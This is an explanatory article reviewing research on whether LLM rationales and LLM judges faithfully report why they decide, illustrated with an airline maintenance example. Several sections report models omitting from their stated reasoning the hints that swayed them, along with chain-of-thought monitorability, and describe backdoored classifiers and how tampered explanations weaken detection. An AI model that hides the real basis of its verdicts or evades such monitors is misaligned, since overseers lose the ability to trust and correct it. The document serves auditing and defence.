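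The choice of scorer also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the first method and seventh by the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* called the ranking stable across scorers, which is hard to reconcile with this analysis of the same data.

Young compared the scorers with each other, not with human labels, so nobody can say which is right. The stricter standard seems better for an audit, because a rationale that mentions the inspector in passing but attributes the verdict to the report's wording would still lead the mechanic to appeal on the wrong grounds. But even the most generous scorer found no acknowledgment in 17% of the influenced cases. A developer's claim that its model is "90% faithful" means little unless the developer also reports the hints, the scorer and the scorer's instructions.

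Judging faithfulness by reading is harder still when the reader doesn't know what to look for. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model read chains of thought and label them as faithful or unfaithful. For reasoning written by Qwen3, an open model, the labels had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58 over five datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. Their detector, a logistic regression on features of the model's internal activations, averaged 0.75. An airline that rents the language model it uses as a judge can't build such a detector because it has no access to the model's activations.

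A reviewer cannot infer from a correct verdict that the stated reason is faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step in a chain of reasoning depends on earlier text beyond the steps that logically support it, and counted this excess dependence as unfaithful. On mathematical and multi-step questions, greater excess dependence was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct.

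### Reasoning text and final reply

A reasoning model produces two texts, the chain of thought and the final reply, and a reviewer may see only the second. Young searched both texts for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer. The keywords appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

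Models differed widely in this respect. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93% of the reasoning chains contained a keyword and none of the replies did. For Qwen3.5-27B, a keyword appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply in only 19.6% of cases.

The keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought could easily contain for other reasons, so the gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. It is still too large for such coincidental matches to explain it. If the airline's software stores the judge's reply but not the reasoning, it may well be discarding the only text that mentions the chief inspector.

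### Irrelevant labels and LLM judges

Answering exam questions differs from the work of an LLM judge, which usually grades or compares texts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested judges directly, using a new dataset of 1,000 summaries on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. In most of the experiments, the judge compared two summaries of the same document, both paraphrases written by the same language model. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so a good judge should usually call a tie.

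The researchers kept the summaries fixed and varied the labels attached to them:

- **Blind:** the summaries carry no labels.
- **Truth:** candidate 1 carries the label "LLM" and candidate 2 the label "TradML", for older software that builds a summary by copying sentences. In these pairs a language model had in fact written both.
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges with no information in them.
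- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides under the Flip labels, then receives the Truth labels and may revise its verdict.

Five small open models served as judges. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each model preferred candidate 1 when the prompt asked for a direct verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
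| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split close to evenly. They never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed ties. With the Truth labels, three of them chose candidate 1 every time. The summaries had not changed, so the labels must have caused the change.

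It is less clear how the labels changed the verdicts. If the judges had been following the word "LLM", swapping the labels should have moved their preference to candidate 2, but it stayed with candidate 1. Tapwal and colleagues describe this in one place as strong anchoring to the labels and in another as a modest movement away from them. The counts support only the narrower conclusion that adding labels changed many verdicts and swapping them did not reverse the change. The badges in the Placebo condition had a similar effect on most judges, but pushed Qwen2.5-7B towards candidate 2.

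In the Reveal-After results, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after receiving the other set of labels. Mistral-7B changed its verdict in 76% of cases, even though it had chosen candidate 1 in all 1,000 cases when it saw only one set, whichever set that was. The content of the new labels can hardly explain Mistral-7B's changes. Perhaps being given a correction was enough to prompt a different answer.

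Tapwal and colleagues studied the rationales separately from the verdicts by taking the cases where a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They used embeddings, which represent each text as a vector of numbers, to test whether the rationale was closer in meaning to a description of the label that the condition favoured. This was true of about 43% of Mistral-7B's rationales and 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but at most about 10% for the other three judges. So for two of the judges, labels often affected the explanation even when they did not change the verdict.

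The study also reports that rationales differed from their Blind versions by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These distances are hard to believe. The distance is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5. Two short explanations of the same verdict on the same document would normally have a clearly positive similarity.

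Labels also had almost no effect when the two summaries were identical, and the judges called between 976 and 987 of every 1,000 such pairs a tie. A label could apparently sway them only if the wording differed, which it nearly always does in real cases. The study gives no confidence intervals. Its judges are also far weaker than the models a company would rent today, so the effects may differ in size for those models.

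### Locking the evidence

In a test by Tapwal and colleagues, prompting judges to reason before deciding did not stop irrelevant labels from swaying them. The prompt told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. This helped in the Blind condition, where the judges declared between 710 and 840 ties per 1,000 pairs. With the Truth labels, ties fell to between 76 and 215, and candidate 1 won between 660 and 920 times.

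The criteria even made some problems worse. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted direct verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points and criterion-based verdicts by 9 to 14. A more assertive tone had a similar effect. The judge may have been responding to length while citing a criterion such as completeness as its reason.

The remedy that worked, called Proof-Before-Preference, splits the job into three turns:

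1. The judge writes notes on each summary under each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict, and nobody can edit the notes afterwards.
2. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
3. The scores add up to a ranking, with a one-sentence justification that must refer to the notes.

With this procedure, the judges declared between 816 and 937 ties in every labelling condition, and their few preferences split almost evenly. They revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal, compared with 76% to 85% without it. Padding moved their verdicts by no more than 2 points. They cited the padding as a merit in 15% to 26% of their rationales, compared with 30% to 55% for direct verdicts and 48% to 70% for criterion-based ones.

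These figures make the lock look slightly better than it is. Most of the pairs were true ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have looked perfectly stable. Adding up a few whole-number scores also makes equal totals likely for similar texts. It matters more whether a locked judge still picks the better summary when one is clearly better. The judges almost always preferred language-model summaries to those from the older software, but the study does not report these results separately for each procedure.

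With a lock, the airline's judge would first quote the words relevant to each clause of the rubric, here "no injury", and then decide from the quotations alone. The reviewer could check the quotations against the report, but this would not prove that they caused the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues call stability under irrelevant cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. As a simpler precaution, the airline should also leave the reporter's rank and base out of the prompt unless the rubric needs them.

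### The case for reading the reasoning

In all these experiments, a model needs no intermediate steps to use the cue, whether it is copying a professor's answer or preferring a labelled summary. The cue can therefore easily affect its decision without appearing in the written reasoning. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied harder cases, testing whether automated monitoring could detect models using clues to answer questions they could not answer without them. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for a monitor to detect that use.

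A chain of thought can omit or misdescribe much of the model's reasoning and still contain the steps the model could not do without. This is a weaker claim than faithfulness, and more useful for some purposes. In the maintenance case, if the verdict depends on working out from three dates whether an inspection was overdue, the chain should show traces of that work, but the chief inspector's rank could influence the verdict without appearing in the chain.

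In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over a vast number of simultaneous operations, so a linear account in words has to leave most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava applied other measures to chains that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, and for some models more than half came out as faithful. Letting the models generate more text also greatly increased how often they mentioned the hint.

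A rationale that lists only two true facts about the pump is not false. But if the inspector's opinion decided the case, the rationale leaves out the reason that matters for the mechanic's appeal.

Another test of a rationale is whether it helps people predict the model's other answers. From "Nobody was hurt", a reader would expect the judge to leave the injury label off "Tyre changed, crew unharmed" and to apply it to "Tyre changed, thumb crushed". If readers who have seen the rationale predict such verdicts better than readers who haven't, the rationale carries information about the judge. The comparison is essential because a reader would predict both of these verdicts correctly from common sense alone. An informative test therefore needs cases where a sensible reader would be unsure or the judge is prone to mistakes.

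Training to reason also seems to have made models mention cues more often. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on a cue about unethically obtained information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. The study also examined the cases that the hint test excludes because the model kept its correct answer, which made up 67–76% of the total. Many models failed to mention the cue there too. This omission is not clearly unfaithful, since the cue did not change the answer, but it leaves a reader unaware that the prompt contained a misleading cue.

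The hint test may become less informative as models improve. The online post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, which says the model used such hints much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly ever. When a model ignores a hint, researchers have no influenced answer to score, and its ignoring the hint is only weak evidence that it resists subtler influences. The post maintains that the tests are still mostly usable. Auditors also can't assume that reasoning text will keep getting more informative, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

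## How can a language model's stated reason be checked?

The hint test finds influences that a rationale leaves out, but it needs a planted cue and can't show whether the reason the rationale gives affected the verdict. An auditor can test a stated reason by turning it into a prediction. If the words "no injury" determined the verdict, changing them should change it, and the airline can rerun the judge to check. Most checks of this kind need only the judge's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a rented model.

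### Keeping or removing the cited evidence

The simplest checks apply when the judge quotes the words it relied on, as the evidence lock requires. In a sufficiency test, the judge receives only the quoted words. If the verdict stays the same, those words were enough to produce it. In a necessity test, the judge receives everything except the quoted words. If the verdict changes, the original verdict depended on those words.

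Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on GPT-4o in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. The model labelled network messages between industrial controllers, of the kind that run power grids, as normal or critical. It received each message as six short codes for features such as the type of command, the length and the time since the previous message. After it chose a label, it received a second prompt containing the message, the label and an instruction to copy out the codes that supported the label. The labels were right about 98% of the time on two public datasets.

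GPT-4o kept its label in 95.6% of cases when given only the codes it had quoted, and changed it in 73.2% when those codes were removed. These tests measure how the quoted codes affect the classifier's label, so they don't depend on trusting the model, even though it picked the codes after deciding, which would normally be a reason for suspicion.

Removing the evidence changed 95.3% of the critical labels but only 44.2% of the normal ones. Kong and colleagues report this gap without explaining it, but it probably arises because their prompt tells the model to treat certain signs as critical. A critical message has nothing alarming left once its alarming command is removed, whereas a normal message remains unalarming without its reassuring code and keeps its label. The overall figure of 73% therefore depends on the mix of labels. The two rates imply that about 57% of the tested labels were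 critical, and the same model would have scored closer to 44% on a network with mostly normal traffic.

Removing more codes also lowered the model's stated confidence more, by an average of 0.08 for one code and 0.20 for three. But deleting any three codes from a message of six might lower it about as much. Removing codes at random would show whether the choice of codes matters, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

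The maintenance report shows how badly these tests can work for a verdict that something is absent. Suppose the judge withholds the injury label and quotes "no injury" as its evidence. A sensible judge would respond to edited versions of the report like this:

| Text the judge receives | Does it apply the injury label? |
|---|---|
| "Hydraulic pump replaced, no injury" | No |
| "no injury" | No |
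| "Hydraulic pump replaced" | No |
| "Hydraulic pump replaced, injury" | Yes |

The second row passes the sufficiency test. The third row fails the necessity test, because a report that doesn't mention injuries gives no reason to apply the label. The judge may still have relied on "no injury" when the phrase was there. "Hydraulic pump" would also have passed the sufficiency test. When the verdict is that something is absent, nearly any quotation will pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test, so the results tell us little about what the judge used.

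Repetition causes a similar problem. If the report read "no injury, nobody hurt", deleting either phrase would leave the other to support the verdict, so each would look unnecessary.

The fourth row is more informative because deleting only "no" changes the verdict, which shows that the judge responds to the negation. An auditor should therefore report necessity results separately for each verdict and, for verdicts that something is absent, alter the evidence instead of deleting it. Either test requires one extra call per decision. In the control-system study, the whole procedure cost between $0.42 and $1.42 per thousand inferences, so an airline could afford to test a large sample of its verdicts.

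### Does the suggested change flip the verdict?

The judge can also propose the alteration. The auditor asks it for the smallest change to the report that would lead to the opposite verdict, makes that change, and runs the judge on the new text with the original prompt. This second run should start in a fresh conversation so that the judge's earlier claim doesn't influence the new verdict. If the verdict flips, the change is a valid counterfactual. For the hydraulic report, the judge might suggest replacing "no injury" with "thumb bruised". This avoids the problem with deletion because the new text mentions an injury.

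Language models are bad at predicting their own verdicts. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. Their explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' own decision process, and the changes the models proposed did not always alter the prediction. Kong and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. It proposed a change to one code in each message, and the change flipped the label only 23.4% of the time. Some failures may have been unavoidable, since no single change would flip the label of certain messages.

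Randl and colleagues propose asking the model many times and keeping only the answers that work. They sample proposals at a high temperature, which makes the model's replies more varied, and rerun the model on each one to see whether it works. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries are needed. The procedure produced plausible and valid explanations and was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

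By a rough calculation, this method needs few model calls. If each proposal worked 23.4% of the time, independently of the others, nine proposals would give a 91% chance of at least one success. Each proposal takes one call to write and one to test, so nine would take 18 calls, whereas permutation SHAP needed at least 440 for a loan with 21 facts. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model that misunderstands its own verdict on a report may make the same mistake in all nine proposals.

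If the airline reruns the judge with the proposed edit and the verdict changes, it has seen that this edit changes this verdict and no longer has to rely on the judge's account of itself. Randl and colleagues are much more skeptical of quoted evidence, which they think is only the model's guess at an explanation, drawn from its training data.

A valid counterfactual can still be uninformative. Replacing "no injury" with "two mechanics killed" would flip almost any judge's verdict and would not show where its threshold lies. "Thumb bruised" is a better test, and the auditor should prefer the smallest edit that flips the verdict. Even then, the counterfactual shows only one change that would flip it. Removing the chief inspector's opinion from the report's header could also flip it, and the judge might never propose that edit.

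### Does the reason come from the text?

A cruder check measures whether the rationale is about the report at all. It needs no rerun and can screen every decision as it comes in.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, designed this check for classifiers that someone has tampered with. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training, so that a hidden trigger in the input forces a particular label. The classifier works normally on everything else, and ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault because they don't contain the trigger. Liu and Zou found that such a classifier often gives the forced label along with a summary that has little to do with the input. They measure this with a score called Groundedness Drift:

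D = 1 − max(G_words, G_clause)

G_words is the share of content words in the summary that also occur in the input. G_clause is the summary's highest similarity to any single clause of the input, on a standard measure that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. A score of 0 means the summary uses only the input's vocabulary, and 1 means the two have nothing in common.

For the hydraulic report, "The pump was replaced and there was no injury" scores 0, because "pump", "replaced" and "injury" all appear in the report. "Nobody was hurt" is also a fair reading, but it scores 1 because it shares no content words with the report. Liu and Zou accepted this weakness so that the check would not need a second language model to recognise paraphrases.

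The auditor therefore has to compare the score with what is normal for that classifier. The auditor collects 256 cases known to be clean, runs the classifier on them and groups the scores by the label it gave. The threshold for each label is the score that only 5% of its clean cases exceed. When a new case scores above the threshold for its label, the system sends it to a reviewer. The method uses a common threshold for labels that are too rare, because if a label has only 20 clean cases, a single one of them determines its threshold. The procedure also needs a classifier that usually reuses the input's wording. A classifier that habitually paraphrases would have clean scores close to 1, so tampered cases could not score noticeably higher.

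Liu and Zou tested the check on two models with 7 billion parameters, five datasets and four families of attack. Without the check, at least 98.7% of the attacks produced the attacker's label. The table gives the range across the four families of how many still got through:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (two datasets) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Types of question | 0% | 0% |
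| Toxic comments | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| News topics | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean cases. It failed badly only on news topics with Qwen, where it missed half of the attacks from one family. It caught almost all attacks from the same family on Mistral, so the problem probably lies in how Qwen writes its summaries.

An older method prompts the model to reason and then tests whether the reasoning supports the answer. It let through more than 90% of the attacks in 35 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Reviewers are likely to apply much the same test when they read a rationale, so they could miss these attacks too. A tampered model can generate a fairly consistent argument for its forced label, but the tampering tends to show because the argument isn't about the input text.

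The signal weakens considerably if the attacker manipulates the explanations as well as the labels. A longer procedure, which reruns the model on its own quotations and on parts of the input, recovers some of the signal. Liu and Zou still consider the remaining risk too high for an automatic filter, and call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". Even without an attacker, a low score is weak evidence, because a judge influenced by a cue it doesn't mention can still keep to the report's words.

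### Would acting on the reason help?

The mechanic in the maintenance case wants a reason they can act on. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests whether explanations provide one. Unlike in the earlier checks, a fixed set of rules makes the decision, and the language model explains refusals to the person who made the request. The rules give an exact answer to every possible request, so a program can check whether the explanation would help.

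One case comes from American public housing. A family has net assets above the limit of $100,000 and also owns a home suitable to live in. The rules bar admission for either fact. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, explained that the assets exceeded the limit, and it cited the correct regulation. Suppose the family meets every other condition:

| Net assets | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
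|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Yes | Refuse |
| Below the limit | Yes | Refuse |
| Above the limit | No | Refuse |
| Below the limit | No | Admit |

The family starts in the first row. If it follows the explanation and brings its assets below the limit, it moves to the second row, and the agency refuses it again. The explanation was true, and it passes the sufficiency test because high assets are enough for a refusal. It fails the necessity test because the agency would refuse the family even without them. For the hydraulic report, failing the necessity test proved little about whether the judge had used the evidence, but here it matters because lowering its assets does not get the family approved.

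Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval. The change must not alter the request itself, because a student who wants one kind of grant isn't helped by learning that another kind was available. To test an explanation, let C be the set of changeable facts it cites, and let R₁, R₂, … be the reasons for the refusal, each a minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal for that request. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C shares at least one fact with every reason. In the housing case, R₁ is {assets}, R₂ is {home} and C is {assets}, so the explanation fails because C shares no fact with R₂. An explanation that cited both facts would be recourse-valid.

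This makes it possible to predict from the rules alone when a single correct reason will not be enough. The study covers seven rule systems: four that control access to computer systems and three that decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons could not be resolved by addressing only one. In the seventh, which governs permissions on a code-sharing site, all the reasons involved the person's role, so changing the role resolved them all.

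The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. The main prompt supplied the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. On refusals sampled for having several reasons, the share of explanations that were recourse-valid varied enormously:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
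| 5 frontier models | 92–99% |

Four of the open models scored between 89% and 99% when they could reason first, up from between 40% and 77%. But even the frontier models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more separate reasons.

Checking whether the stated reason was correct did not reveal these failures. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% offered no way to get approved. On refusals with several reasons, correctness separated the valid explanations from the rest with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

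Language models that graded the explanations had the same weakness, but only when asked whether the reasons were correct. Three graders gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62. Arunkumar V also asked the graders whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. On that question, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An organisation that uses a language model to check its refusal letters should ask the second question, and should first test the grader on cases where the organisation can compute the answer.

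Asking the explaining model what the person should change made almost no difference in the three models that Arunkumar V tried. Asking it to name every rule behind the refusal raised the recourse-valid share by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%. But the explanations became longer, and in most of the small models a larger part of what they cited was irrelevant. It is safer for the organisation to compute the reasons from its own rules and have the model put them into words. Three small models that received every reason this way averaged a recourse-valid share of 95%.

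Recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if it never mentions that change. An explanation that cites every fact always passes. When Arunkumar V applied the changes that three models recommended, they led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. With facts such as citizenship held fixed, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons in the three benefit systems could not be turned into approvals. These shares count every combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. The study doesn't measure whether the models tell people that nothing they do will help, which for some applicants would be the most useful thing to know.

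The airline can't run this check exactly on its LLM judge, because the judge's verdicts aren't determined by a written set of rules. If the judge's stated reason for an injury flag is a single phrase, the airline can correct that phrase and run the judge again. If the flag remains, the mechanic needs to know the other reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

### Rules for a whole judge

LLM judges lack a global explanation, and an auditor cannot get one by checking a single case. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to build one by collecting checked explanations of single decisions and merging them into rules. The judges they study are guard models, which label messages as harmful or harmless.

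The first stage, called CLoVE, explains one decision:

1. A second language model proposes concepts that would support each possible verdict.
2. LIME finds the words in the message that moved the judge towards each verdict.
3. A further prompt removes any concept that those words don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form a sentence with a BECAUSE part for the verdict and a DESPITE part against it.

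In one example, a user asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, and the judge wrongly labels the message harmful. CLoVE attributes the label to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The DESPITE part shows whoever maintains the judge's criteria which exception they should add.

The second stage, GloVE, groups similar concepts from many such explanations. A language model generates several names for each group, and a separate program estimates which concepts imply each name. GloVE picks the name implied by the most concepts, merges only those concepts, and repeats until the list is short. This produces rules such as "harmful if the message requests a weapon, despite a video-game setting". Anyone can then apply the rules to new messages and count how often the results match the judge's decisions.

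On seven datasets, the rules agreed with the guard model Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of messages and with Llama Guard on 57% to 97%. The highest figures need some caution because they come from datasets made up mostly of harmful requests, where a rule that always answered "harmful" would also agree with the guard model most of the time. A simpler method, which builds a decision tree from single words, agreed with Llama Guard more often than the rules did on five of the seven datasets. But its F1 score was below 0.3 on three datasets, so it was often poor at telling the two verdicts apart.

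Gajcin and colleagues also altered the messages and report that the rules were more robust than the judges. On one dataset, adding unrelated text around each message lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points but raised the accuracy of the rules by 4. This robustness is a fault in rules meant to describe the judge rather than replace it, because the rules and the judge must have disagreed on many of the altered messages. An auditor who relied on the rules would have concluded that the added text did not reduce the judge's accuracy.

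People also found the rules hard to use. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues tried to predict a judge's verdict on ten messages. Those with GloVE's rules got 60% right and those with the word-based tree got 58%, which is not a significant difference. Nobody made predictions without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped.

### Explanations decoded from internal states

Every check so far treats the judge as a black box. A developer with access to the model's internals could instead try to generate the explanation from the computation that produced the verdict. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that works roughly this way. The model feeds its internal vectors, called latent states, back into itself up to six times and then gives its labels, without writing out its reasoning in words. If someone wants an explanation, a second, smaller language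 model writes one from the conversation and the latent states.

The main benefit is speed. The largest version of RealGuard takes 57 milliseconds per decision, while a comparable guard model that writes its reasoning first takes 792. RealGuard's labels were also slightly more accurate on average. An explanation adds about 245 milliseconds, but only for decisions that somebody chooses to audit.

It is less clear how much the latent states contribute to the explanations. Another language model judged whether each explanation was acceptable, and people who checked 386 of these judgements agreed with about 95% of them:

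| What the explaining model receives | 3-billion-parameter guard | 8-billion-parameter guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and latent states | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Latent states only | 38.1% | 59.0% |
| Conversation only | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The figure for the conversation alone is the same for both guards because it comes from a single explaining model that received nothing from either guard. That model still wrote an acceptable explanation about five times out of six by reading the conversation and producing a sensible reason. Adding the latent states raised the figure by only 3 to 4 percentage points. An explanation counted as acceptable if it fit the conversation and supported a judgement, so the figures measure plausibility. The researchers trained the explaining model to reproduce shortened versions of existing written rationales, so it learned what a good reason looks like but had no direct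 record of what the latent states had computed. They state that useful explanations don't establish causal faithfulness.

A decoder's training can affect its output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler decoders that translate a model's internal state into the words the model seems to favour. The researchers fitted one decoder on English text and another on Chinese text, then gave both the same internal states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two disagreed on the top word for every prompt, while decoders fitted on different samples of one language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. RealGuard uses a different decoder, but the result is a reason to ask how much of any decoded explanation comes from the decoder.

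In an example from the RealGuard study, a user asks whether digoxin, a heart drug, is fatal, and an assistant replies that it is not. An overdose of digoxin can kill, so the reply is dangerous, but the guard model labels it unharmful. The decoded explanation, that the reply "provides factual information without any negative implications", is fluent and supports the label. A reviewer who didn't know about the drug would find nothing in that explanation to question.

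## How do the two kinds of explanation compare on the same decisions?

Most of the experiments so far test either feature attributions or written reasons, on different models and tasks. A fair comparison needs a decision that a small classifier and a language model can both make from the same facts. Loan approval is one such decision, because a loan application is a short list of facts that fits in either a table or a prompt.

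### Predicting who repays a loan

In the loan study mentioned earlier, AlMarri and colleagues compared three language models with a model built using LightGBM, a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees. They trained the LightGBM model on 80% of about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The language models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and no training on the task. All four models estimated the chance of repayment from the same 21 facts, and the SHAP values come from 250 loans.

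The table gives each model's AUROC (0.5 is guessing) and the importance of five features, based on the size of their SHAP values. Grade (A to G) and sub-grade (A1 to G5) are the lender's risk ratings.

| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
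| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

LightGBM predicted best, and averaging its predictions with Gemma's lowered the AUROC to 0.70. Feature importance was broadly similar across the four models, with the lender's ratings and the borrower's income near the top for all of them. The ratings already summarise the lender's view of the risk, and a model using only the grade would do fairly well, so this similarity is less impressive than it seems.

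The models differed more in how they used the features. All three language models relied most on the grade, which LightGBM hardly used. A sub-grade of B3 already implies grade B, so a model trained on the data gains little from the grade itself. Loan length ranked third for LightGBM but had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen.

A higher interest rate lowered the language models' estimates of repayment but raised LightGBM's. The language models' response seems more sensible, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. AlMarri and colleagues don't investigate the difference, but a likely reason is that LightGBM had already accounted for most of that risk through the sub-grade. The interest rate then only distinguished between loans with similar ratings, and among those a higher rate can go with more repayment. As with asthma and pneumonia, the pattern may describe the records correctly but still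 be terrible advice for applicants, who shouldn't conclude that asking for a higher rate would help.

The researchers also prompted each language model to classify each feature's effect on an application as positive, negative or absent. All three models output "negative" for the ratio of debt to income, which matched the SHAP values of Llama and Qwen. But Gemma's SHAP values were positive at high ratios, so heavy debt raised its estimate of repayment, contrary to its output.

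This contradiction is weaker evidence against written rationales than it first appears. The prompt named one feature and asked about its effect on applications in general, so Gemma's answer may have been a reasonable statement about lending rather than a description of how it made its own estimates. The models also wrote a short explanation for each loan, but the reported results compare only the general statements with SHAP. SHAP is also an imperfect measure, particularly for features as closely related as these. The contradiction does show that an auditor can't learn how a model uses a feature by asking it what the feature usually means.

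The same group tested this more widely in December 2025. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and added two tasks, predicting which Polish companies would go bankrupt and which finance workers in Hong Kong would not renew their licences. They classed a feature's effect as positive if its SHAP values rose with its value (a correlation above 0.1), negative if they fell, and neutral in between. They then counted how often the model's stated effect matched, averaged over the three tasks:

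| Model | Stated effect only | Stated effect with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33% agreement. Asking for a reason raised every model's average, but agreement rose in only seven of the twelve combinations of model and task and fell in four. Each task has only 12 to 20 features, so a single feature changes the figure by 5 to 8 percentage points.

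AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the feature names. A word like "profit" sounds favourable however the model uses the number beside it. They suggest replacing the names in the prompt with neutral codes to see how much the names matter.

The models in both studies are small and old by current standards. On the licence task, two of the four ranked people worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44. Faithful explanations of those two models' predictions would mainly be useful as evidence that the models should no longer be used.

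### Do two records describe the same thing?

One study uses newer models for entity resolution, which means deciding whether two database records refer to the same thing. For example, one record might describe a Nikon D850 camera with a full-frame sensor and another a Nikon D750. An airline has to make the same kind of decision when two people report one incident.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets. In one reply, each model gave its verdict, a score for the importance of each word or field, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the verdict. The researchers call these scores and edits self-explanations. They tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten solved examples.

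They compared the self-explanations with three methods that work by changing the records and rerunning the model:

- Lemon is a version of LIME for pairs of records.
- Minun looks for the shortest series of edits that makes one record more like the other and reverses the verdict.
- CERTA finds another record that gets the opposite verdict and copies its values across until the verdict changes. It repeats this with many records, and a field's score is the share of reversals in which that field had changed.

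To score the importance rankings, the researchers removed the top-ranked 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the accuracy of the verdicts at each step with F1. The area under the resulting curve is small if the ranking is faithful, because accuracy should collapse once the words that matter are gone. To score the edits, they applied each one and counted how often the verdict reversed. These are the averages for Claude when the features were single words:

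| Explanation | Area after removal (lower is better) | Edits that reversed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's own, plain prompt | 0.18 | 75% |
| Claude's own, step-by-step prompt | 0.19 | 76% |
| Claude's own, ten solved examples | 0.13 | 78% |
| Lemon | 0.06 | – |
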